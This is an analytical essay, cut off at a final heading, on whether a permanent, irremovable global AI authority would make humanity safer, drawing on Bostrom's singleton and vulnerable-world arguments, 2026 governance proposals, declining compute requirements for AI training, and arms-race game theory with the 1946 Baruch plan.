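# Would a permanent global AI authority make humanity safer?

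## What a permanent global AI authority would be

A global AI authority is an international body with the power to set and enforce binding limits on the development and use of advanced AI in every state. No such body exists. The authority would be permanent if it had no end date and no outside actor could remove it, either lawfully or in practice. People who think the world needs a global authority still have to decide whether it should be permanent. The dispute here is over whether states should want to create a permanent authority if they could. Whether they could is a separate and difficult question.

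### The harm it would guard against

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes three ways it could happen: everybody dies, civilisation collapses and never recovers, or civilisation survives in a dreadful form that nobody can escape. The definition depends on permanent loss rather than the number of deaths. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, but it was not an existential catastrophe because Europe recovered. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be one, even if it came to power without bloodshed.

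The example of the tyranny matters because a body with worldwide powers could prevent an existential catastrophe or become one. Defenders and critics of permanence can therefore agree on the definition and the aim but disagree about which danger is larger.

Existential security is Ord's term for a condition in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. A treaty that kept AI safe for thirty years and then fell apart would have done a lot of good, but it would not have brought existential security, because the low risk would not have lasted. Ord makes reaching this condition the first task in his strategy for humanity, before a long period of reflection about what to do with the future. Existential security does not require a world authority, since defences spread across many separate states would meet the definition if they held. A world authority would also not guarantee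 it, because the authority could add to the danger.

### What the authority would have to do

A global AI authority in the full sense would need the power of enforcement and jurisdiction over every state, both of which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lacks. The IAEA inspects civil nuclear programmes under agreements with individual states. When it finds a breach, its board can report the matter to the UN Security Council, which may or may not act. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their weapons programmes lie outside the agency's reach.

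Enforcement would probably start with hardware, for reasons Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, gave in a June 2026 essay for the magazine Persuasion. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, and the leading chip designs come mostly from Nvidia in the United States. The data centres that train the largest models draw as much power as a small city and are visible to satellites. An authority could therefore learn a good deal about who was training what by inspecting a few factories and a few hundred large buildings. Miotti also warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. An authority meant to last for centuries could not rely on today's supply chain, and would need wider powers of surveillance as the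 technology became cheaper.

### Three meanings of "permanent"

People call institutions permanent for quite different reasons, and the case for one kind of permanence does not carry over to another.

People who call a body permanent sometimes mean only that its charter has no end date. Such a body lasts as long as its members want it. The IAEA's statute, in force since 1957, has no end date. The Covenant of the League of Nations had none either, but its members voted to dissolve the League in April 1946. Diplomats often mean no more than this by "permanent". The UN's long-running talks on cyber security eventually produced a "permanent mechanism" for further dialogue, as a technology adviser recounts in The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, but two decades after the talks began, the norms they produced are still voluntary.

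Sometimes people call an authority permanent because its rules are hard to amend, which lawyers call entrenchment. Amending the UN Charter, for example, requires a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The most recent amendment took effect in 1973. But entrenchment does not make members obey the rules or stay in the organisation. Indonesia withdrew from the UN in 1965 and rejoined the following year.

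In the strongest sense, a permanent body is one that nobody can remove. No international institution has reached this point, though a permanent seat on the Security Council probably comes closest. A permanent member can veto its own expulsion and refuse to ratify any amendment that would take its seat away, so legally nobody can remove it. In 1971, however, the General Assembly decided that the government in Beijing, not the one in Taipei, represented China. The majority got around Taipei's veto by treating the matter as a question of who represented China rather than as an expulsion, and the Taipei government lost the seat. A truly unremovable body would have to be secure in practice as well as in law, so that no coalition could cut off its funding, defy it, conquer it or reinterpret the rules to get rid of it.

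The dispute is about an authority that could not be removed. An AI agency whose charter has no end date would be an ordinary international organisation, and constitutions around the world contain rules that are hard to change.

A permanent authority could still have officials who face election every four years and rules that are easy to revise. It could even have the right to close itself down, since the definition rules out removal only by outsiders. It is plausible that a permanent body would lead to permanent rulers or permanent rules, but critics who worry about this need to argue for it.

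### Singletons, and whether an AI authority would be one

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) named the most general form of this idea a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

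A world government is only one kind of singleton. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could qualify, and so could a superintelligent machine (an AI far more capable than any human) if nobody could thwart it, even if the people living under it hardly noticed it. Some of Bostrom's examples involve no government. If all advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, those values and everyone who held them would together count as an agency in his broad sense. A moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment might also qualify. Once enough people followed it and could detect cheats, the holdouts would do better by joining, and the code would spread to everybody. Conversely, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

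An authority confined to AI could have Bostrom's two powers or lack them. For example, an inspectorate might have a worldwide mandate to license large training runs and shut down unlicensed data centres. If a great power could expel the inspectors and carry on, the inspectorate would have neither power.

One way the authority could become impossible to remove is by being strong enough to withstand the governments with the largest armies. That amounts to the power to prevent threats to its own supremacy. Its charter might give it no say over taxes or borders, but Bostrom allows for a singleton that merely enforces a few background conditions. This suggests that the test is what the authority could control rather than how much it controls from day to day. If it could withstand every army, it could presumably impose a tax if it decided to. And as more of the economy and of military power comes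 to depend on AI, a mandate limited to AI restricts the authority less.

The other way is through incentives, if every state came to find that it loses by defecting, much as the holdouts do under the moral code. Such an authority could be impossible to remove in practice even with no army and no power over taxes, and it would not obviously be a singleton. But it would last only as long as the incentives did, and it is hard to see who could guarantee those for centuries. The more confident one wants to be that the authority will survive a change in what states want, the closer it has to come to being a singleton.

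Bostrom thinks a singleton, once formed, might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. He does not recommend this, and writes that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one.

### The proposals of 2026

None of the main proposals that governments and campaigners made up to December 2026 comes near this.

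The proposal that goes furthest towards a new institution is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the call, and leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it at publication. The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators real access, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification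 and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

Støre compared this institution to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The comparison fits because neither body could force a great power to stop. The call is not binding, and it does not create an agency or set the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. The text does not specify how long the institution would last or who could close it.

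Campaigners for a treaty against superintelligence want a much stricter rule, but not a stronger body. Under Miotti's plan, member countries would do all the enforcing, by preventing the development of superintelligence at home and responding to outsiders with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Protesters from the movement Stop The AI Race asked in November for a treaty between Washington and Beijing similar to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to HeadTopics' *Manifestations Stop The AI Race*. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain that also seek a ban, though national laws cannot by themselves bind other countries.

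The other initiatives of the autumn are softer:

- On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced the Paris Call, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The developers promise to disclose known risks and to build in ways of interrupting their models. The French announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions, as Libnanews reported in *International security of the AI* (2026).
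- On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).
- On 30 November the British government announced that it would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), listed four guardrails, including human control and independent checks on developers, but proposed no new authority. Britain hopes for signatures at a summit in November 2027, as the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

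The United States, which has the most AI to regulate, opposes even these modest plans. At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The US treasury secretary said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended with a decision to keep talking until 2028 and no commitment to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

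None of these proposals would create a body that could never be removed, and most would not create a new body at all. The debate about permanence concerns what a much stronger authority should look like if governments ever decided to create one.

### The two positions

Supporters of a permanent AI authority argue that humanity would be safer if nobody could remove it, because dangerous inventions will keep coming and any protection that can lapse will one day lapse at the wrong moment. Opponents respond that any authority may contain a mistake from its founding or come under the control of people who would misuse it, so humanity is safer if it keeps the power to remove the authority and repair the damage.

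Few authors defend full permanence outright, so the case for it has to draw on arguments for related conclusions. Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems that separate states may be unable to solve, which is a reason to have one but not to make it irremovable. His later "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that some future invention would by default destroy the civilisation that made it, which supports strong global governance for as long as such inventions remain possible. Ord argues that risk must stay low but leaves open which institutions could keep it low. Miotti wants a prohibition policed by states. A defender of permanence must also show that no authority people could remove would last long enough.

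## The argument from inventions that could destroy civilisation

The case for a lasting world authority usually starts from the danger of future inventions. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent anything.

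His main illustration is an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his alternative version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stay quiet without telling them why. A government could close the physics departments, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery anyway.

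In the optimistic version, after nuclear bombs had destroyed a few cities, states might confiscate glass and batteries, search homes and execute people on the spot for having banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb. Szilard could not have known beforehand whether physics would make such bombs easy to build, and Bostrom argues that inventors take the same kind of chance with each new invention.

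### What the hypothesis claims

The formal claim is conditional. If technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He means a world with three features, all of which describe the present one:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose it.
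- There is limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have widely differing motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as world output falling by more than half for longer than a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity. World output fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

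This bar is well below existential catastrophe, since humanity could recover from either event. Bostrom sets it low because he wants to know what would outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and world government, and he thinks a disaster short of extinction could be enough. He also describes a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. The difference matters for permanence. Someone could accept a strong world authority to prevent devastation but refuse one that nobody could remove, reasoning that people can recover from devastation but perhaps not from a bad permanent government. A defender of permanence therefore has good reason to want the stricter version, which is harder to establish.

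### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the ways a technology could devastate civilisation into four types. An authority that governed only AI would protect well against one type and partially against the other three.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that somebody in the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause it. Easy nukes are the standard example, but an invention that is harder to use can also qualify if it is more destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen in a year that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. An AI authority could block the training of a model that could help amateurs make such a pathogen, but it could do little about a discovery that biologists made without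 AI.

A Type-2a vulnerability arises when a few powerful actors have both the means to devastate civilisation and an incentive to use them. In the "safe first strike" scenario, missile submarines are easy to track and launches are hard to detect. Whichever superpower attacked first would suffer fairly little damage, so fear of being attacked could be enough to start a war. Bostrom also puts a race to build superintelligence in this category. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it was safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. An AI authority is best suited to this problem, because a limit that bound every developer would remove much of the reason to hurry.

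Type-2b covers damage from many actors who each do a little harm. The example is "worse global warming", in which the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. An AI authority would not help with emissions. It might help if the small harmful act were a use of AI, for example if every company gave up a little more control to its AI systems because its competitors had done so.

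Finally, a Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden danger that even careful and well-coordinated people would miss. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter. Scientists have made the kind of mistake that could lead to such a disaster. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, they expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. An AI authority could demand extra checks before a risky training run and stop rivals from rushing ahead in the meantime. But it would still approve a run that its experts mistakenly thought was safe.

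The argument applies to all inventions, not just AI. Anyone who uses it to defend an AI authority must therefore either argue that the inventions that could destroy civilisation will come from AI, perhaps because AI will speed up invention in every other field, or accept that the authority needs a much wider mandate.

### From vulnerability to permanence

One can turn the hypothesis into an argument for permanence as follows:

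1. The urn may contain black balls, and continued invention would eventually bring one out.
2. Only extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance can protect the world against black balls in general.
3. States would need longer to build that capacity than a black ball would give them, so they have to build it in advance.
4. Dangerous inventions will keep coming.
5. Therefore, once states have the capacity, they must never let it lapse.

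Bostrom argues for the first three. He leaves open whether black balls exist, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that there are none.

He defends the second premise by considering the alternatives. Stopping all technological development would be close to impossible, and he thinks succeeding would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate forever. Slowing down dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones is worthwhile but does not solve the problem if destruction keeps its advantage over defence.

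Changing people's motives would not help much with Type-1 vulnerabilities either. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut that risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a future black ball would be so destructive that one willing person could cause devastation, or whether it would take a hundred or a hundred thousand. Halving the number of such people makes a difference only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one.

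That leaves policing and governance. For policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, software analyses the footage, and officers step in when it flags something. At about $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. But domestic surveillance cannot stop a government from launching a first strike, so he thinks the world would also need effective global governance.

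The third premise rests on how slowly states cooperate. Both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that nuclear war could destroy them, yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Negotiators need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, settle its terms and win over the holdouts, and by then a country that had agreed may have changed its mind. A black ball might leave only hours or days to act. Bostrom imagines a popular blogger explaining how anyone could use last week's laboratory result to cause mass destruction. He suggests that states could build a surveillance system beforehand and leave most of it switched off, though he admits this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism".

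Bostrom calls the argument a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and governance, meaning that other reasons could outweigh it. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he makes no overall judgement about whether to adopt them. He also lists dangers of stronger policing and governance, including the capture of a world government. In practice he would start with partial measures, such as closer oversight of biotechnology laboratories.

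He does not argue for a body that nobody could remove, or even for a new institution. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would in theory suffice for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. The final two steps of the argument therefore have to come from another author.

### Does the need ever end?

Bostrom's own point that vulnerabilities can close as well as open complicates the conclusion. The easy-nukes period would end when people could afford technology that kept the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or when civilisation had declined so far that nobody could make the bombs. If neither happened, the world would stay vulnerable permanently, and he thinks adequate protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

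Protection would be needed forever if some vulnerability never closed, or if new ones kept appearing before people had dealt with the old ones. Both are possible, but neither follows from the hypothesis, which would be true even if only one invention could ever destroy civilisation and the danger from it lasted fifty years. New inventions may also become rare. Bostrom uses the term "technological maturity" for a state in which humanity has come close to the greatest control over nature that is feasible. Few surprises would remain at that point, so an authority would be needed only if some existing technology still favoured destruction.

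A defender of permanence can best reply that nobody would know when the urn was empty. People might close the authority after a century without a black ball, only to draw one a year later. This is a serious point, but it supports great caution about closing the authority rather than making closure impossible. The same uncertainty also weakens the case for permanence, since the founders could hardly be sure that the danger would never pass.

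A lapse also would not necessarily put states back where they began. Bostrom says that a full surveillance system would take many years to set up, but he means starting from today's world. States that had run an authority for forty years would still have trained inspectors, tested equipment and a treaty they could revive. Rebuilding might take months. But if the authority had fallen apart because its members no longer trusted each other, the equipment would not help much, and rebuilding might take decades.

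A capacity that never lapses also does not require a body that nobody can remove. France has replaced its constitution many times since 1789 and has had police under nearly all of them. States could in principle replace one AI authority with another in the same way, as long as the new one was working before the old one closed. Anyone who argues from the fifth step to a permanent authority has to show that such handovers would eventually fail.

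### The falling cost of dangerous AI

There is a more specific reason to expect that control of AI would have to last, and it does not depend on drawing any new black ball. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes how governments could restrain AI development by banning training runs above a set amount of computation and moving all large clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours such restraint. But developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so each year they need less computation to reach the same capability, a difficulty Miotti also raised. A limit that was safe when set becomes too generous, so governments have to keep lowering it and monitor smaller and smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concludes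 that the amount of computing power inspectors monitor has to grow over time or be large from the start.

If the computation needed for some capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it is the original amount divided by *g* to the power *t*. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today and *g* is 3. After ten years, training it would need roughly 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, which is lower by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

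A high-end gaming card can sustain about 10¹⁴ operations a second. It would need about 32,000 years for the original training run and a little over six months for the run ten years later. These estimates ignore the card's limited memory, but also any improvement in the cards. Barnett gives training on a single consumer card as an example of when control through computing power would probably become infeasible.

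The requirement's rate of decline is much less certain than this suggests. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that it falls about threefold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5-fold using a different method. Some estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes the models that reached each capability level with the least computation so far, fits a trend for each level and averages the trends using weights the author chose by judgement. It finds that the requirement halves every two months.

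Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Its author puts little trust in any single number because developers often keep their training computation secret, benchmarks go out of date quickly, and some of the trend lines rest on a handful of models. A few of these lines imply implausible gains of 30,000-fold a year.

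The range matters a great deal over a decade:

| Yearly gain | Operations needed after 5 years | Operations needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 × 10²² |
| 3× (the worked example) | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 50× (high end of Epoch AI's interval) | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁹ |

The lower right of the table cannot be a realistic forecast, because at 10¹⁶ operations a gaming card would train the dangerous model in under two minutes. Gains of tenfold a year must therefore slow down well before the decade ends, though nobody knows when. But even the slowest rate in the table would be a problem for an inspector. After ten years at that rate, about thirty gaming cards could train the model in a year, if their owner could make them work together efficiently.

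There is also some evidence that a limit on computation would itself slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much extra computation each omission required. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain at that scale, and they estimate that the others in the literature contribute a further gain of less than tenfold.

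Most of the remainder seems to come from improvements that work better with more computation. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat an older design by a factor of 7.9 at an easy performance target and 29 at a harder one. By their extrapolation, the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data explain 88 per cent of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that without the growth in computation, the apparent improvement would have been much smaller. If that is right, an authority that capped the biggest training runs would have to keep up with slower improvement than the table suggests.

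Relying on this would be unwise. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ operations, while the conclusions reach up to 10²³. Better data probably explains a good part of the progress too, and people with little hardware can achieve some of those gains, for example by training a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the computation. A cap would not stop anyone from imitating powerful models that already existed.

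Open-weight models, which anyone can download, could undo a training limit faster than any algorithm. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the largest open models fit into about a terabyte. Nobody can reliably verify that every copy of a model has been deleted. Once a dangerous model is public, it no longer matters how much computation the next one would take. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is therefore a rough measure of how long an authority would have to act, but it isn't safe to plan around because it depends on which capabilities one compares and on what developers decide to publish.

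This gives a better argument for lasting control than the urn does. People could identify the danger in advance, and creating it gets cheaper every year while research continues. A ten-year treaty with a fixed limit would therefore be weakest on the day it expired.

Yet the same facts count against permanence in one respect. Barnett expects that control through computing power would eventually fail if algorithms kept improving, so an authority that nobody could remove would outlast the protection it provided. To keep that protection, the authority would have to restrict the research itself, which Barnett thinks would be necessary for any pause longer than a few months, or monitor ever smaller machines and their owners. Barnett recommends that governments act now to keep the option of restraint open, but does not propose a permanent body.

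### Objections and replies

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed a draft of Bostrom's paper in November 2018, in a post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous and says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He cites Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had looked for one. Sandberg found that the lethality of weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but that per dollar a nuclear weapon was no more lethal than an AK-47, and that the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

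A defender can reply that the hypothesis does not require a trend, because one black ball is enough. In the easy-nukes story, the data would have looked reassuring until the day of the discovery. This reply defends the hypothesis, but not its use as an argument for strong governance. If that argument is only as strong as the probability of a black ball, and past data give no sign of one, then any estimate of that probability rests mostly on judgement.

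Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers warn against writing general rules with extreme cases in mind, and he thinks policymakers would find it very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more governance against unlikely disasters that governance could cause. He wants people to look for new downsides of governance as well as new upsides. Bostrom mentions several downsides in the published paper, but says they are already well known and does not weigh them. Hanson's warning is especially serious for a permanent authority, because legislators can amend a bad law when they see how it works in ordinary cases, but outsiders have no remedy if an authority that nobody can remove refuses to change.

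Another criticism is that invention is not a random draw. Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that technologies depend on one another in ways that researchers could map. He wants them to use the map to identify inventions that could destroy civilisation and avoid developing them. He admits that the map would be extremely complex, but thinks the burden is on sceptics to prove it impossible.

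Bostrom anticipates part of this. He accepts that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and that drawing one ball might drag others along with it. He would presumably reply to the rest that knowing about a danger does not remove the incentive to create it. In a race to superintelligence, everybody may know roughly where the black ball is and reach for it anyway. A map of dangerous technologies would also be very useful to anyone who wanted to obtain one of them, and he notes that risk assessment can increase risk for this reason. Still, even a rough map would weaken the case for making the authority permanent, because people would have some idea of which dangers lay ahead and when they had passed the worst of them.

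The last objection is that people could use the hypothesis to justify almost any power. If the harm is large enough, even a small chance of it seems to outweigh privacy, national independence and democratic consent. Bostrom tries to prevent this by limiting what the authority could do. It would suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and at the global level it would deal only with coordination failures that could devastate civilisation. He also suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone sees surveillance data. These limits are sensible, but no outsider could be sure of enforcing them against an authority that nobody could remove.

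Ćirković adds that oppression may create the people the policing is meant to stop. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence, though the mechanism is plausible. By Bostrom's reasoning, even doubling the number of such people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would raise the risk only modestly.

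Overreach is more likely to come from the fall in the computation AI needs, and it could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. An authority might begin by inspecting a few hundred large buildings. If the computation needed for a dangerous model fell by two-thirds each year, the authority's inspectors would within a decade have good reason to want access to gaming computers in people's homes. They would be following their mandate, and if the authority were permanent, nobody outside it could make them stop.

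## The argument that only a single world authority can end arms races

A separate argument for a world authority is based on rivalry between states rather than the dangers of invention itself. This rivalry can push governments to build weapons that they would all prefer nobody had.

### Why rivals race

Suppose two states, A and B, must each decide whether to race to build a dangerous technology or hold back. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each state, with A's first.

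| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state would rather that both hold back (3 each) than that both race (2 each). But whatever B does, A does better by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither government is aggressive or confused.

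An enforcer can end the race by changing the payoffs. Suppose a world authority imposed a 2-point penalty on any state that raced. A would then get 2 instead of 4 for racing if B held back, and 0 instead of 2 if B also raced. A would therefore do better by holding back, whatever B did. If the authority closed and nothing else had changed, the original payoffs would return and the race would resume.

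States that deal with each other every year can sometimes avoid an arms race without an enforcer. Suppose each promises not to race as long as the other doesn't, and to race forever if the other cheats. A state that cheats gains 1 point this year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 point in every later year (2 instead of 3). If it values a point next year at a fraction *d* of a point now, its future losses add up to *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*). That is at least 1 whenever *d* is at least a half, so two fairly patient states would keep the promise.

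This works only if the agreement has no known end date. If it expires in year ten, neither state has anything to lose by racing in year ten, so both will. Neither then gains anything by complying in year nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Real governments rarely reason this exactly, but they do prepare for an expiry date. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 largely stopped the main naval powers from starting new battleships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, and that November Japan began the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the size the treaties had allowed.

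Secrecy is another problem, because a state cannot punish cheating that it does not notice. The threat of retaliation also fails to deter cheating that wins the race outright. If one year's head start gave A a lead that B could never close, A would get 4 every year instead of 3, so it would cheat however patient it was. AI might be like this, since a state with much better AI could use it to build even better AI.

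*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI is harder to coordinate on than nuclear weapons were, partly because inspectors cannot verify restraint, newcomers can enter cheaply, and the same technology has civilian and military uses. Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine as evidence, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on limiting such weapons. The paper is preliminary, and two countries already at war are a poor guide to how rivals at peace would behave.

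### What a singleton could solve

Bostrom lists arms races first among the coordination problems that a singleton, a world order with a single top decision-maker, could solve. He points out that they are costly even when they do not end in war. He also lists a race to colonise space, which in a model by Hanson would use up resources that everyone could have shared.

Another problem is extreme inequality. A state, a small group or even one person might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. The winner might well form a singleton. Bostrom argues that a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. The last problem he raises is evolution toward a terrible outcome, which a singleton could prevent by changing which traits help people or machines to multiply.

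### The nuclear version

After Hiroshima, several prominent thinkers, whom scholars now call nuclear one-worlders, concluded that only a world government could prevent nuclear war. They reasoned, as Jebari and Adler explain in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025), that nuclear weapons let even a small state destroy a large one. Since no state could protect itself any longer, each had more to gain from submitting to a common power.

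Advocates of a single world authority in the 1940s disagreed about how to create it. In November 1945 Albert Einstein called on the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government and hand over their military strength to it. He admitted fearing that it might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more. Bertrand Russell wanted an international government with a monopoly of the major weapons, and in the late 1940s he thought the West should be ready to threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused to join. James Burnham, a former Trotskyist, argued in 1947 that either civilisation would be destroyed or one empire would control all nuclear weapons, and he wanted that empire to be American.

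The American government put forward a narrower plan. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. An earlier American draft, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, had relied on other states knowing in time to respond if one state seized the authority's plants. Baruch added swift penalties for states that broke the rules, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

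The plan failed largely because the two sides disagreed over who would give up what first. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working, while the Soviet Union would have to let in inspectors and abandon its own bomb project. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before they had an inspection system. The Soviet Union also refused to give up the veto, because America and its friends had a majority in the UN and could have voted for punishment when it suited them.

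Neither side behaved as if it expected a deal. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, and Stalin's programme was already under way. The commission endorsed the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The failure points to a serious difficulty with creating an enforcer. States need one because they don't trust each other to keep agreements, but they have to create it by agreement, and during the handover one of them will be more exposed than the other. A defender can reply that states need this much trust only once, to set up the authority, whereas a treaty without an enforcer depends on it every year. But in 1946 states did not trust each other enough to set one up.

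Advocates of world government have also been wrong, at least so far, that the alternative was destruction. The world has gone eight decades without either a world government or a nuclear war. The number of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly through treaties and voluntary cuts by Washington and Moscow. Luck probably helped prevent a war, and the Cuban missile crisis could have ended differently. But this record makes it hard to claim that only a single authority can restrain an arms race.

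### A world state as the end of history

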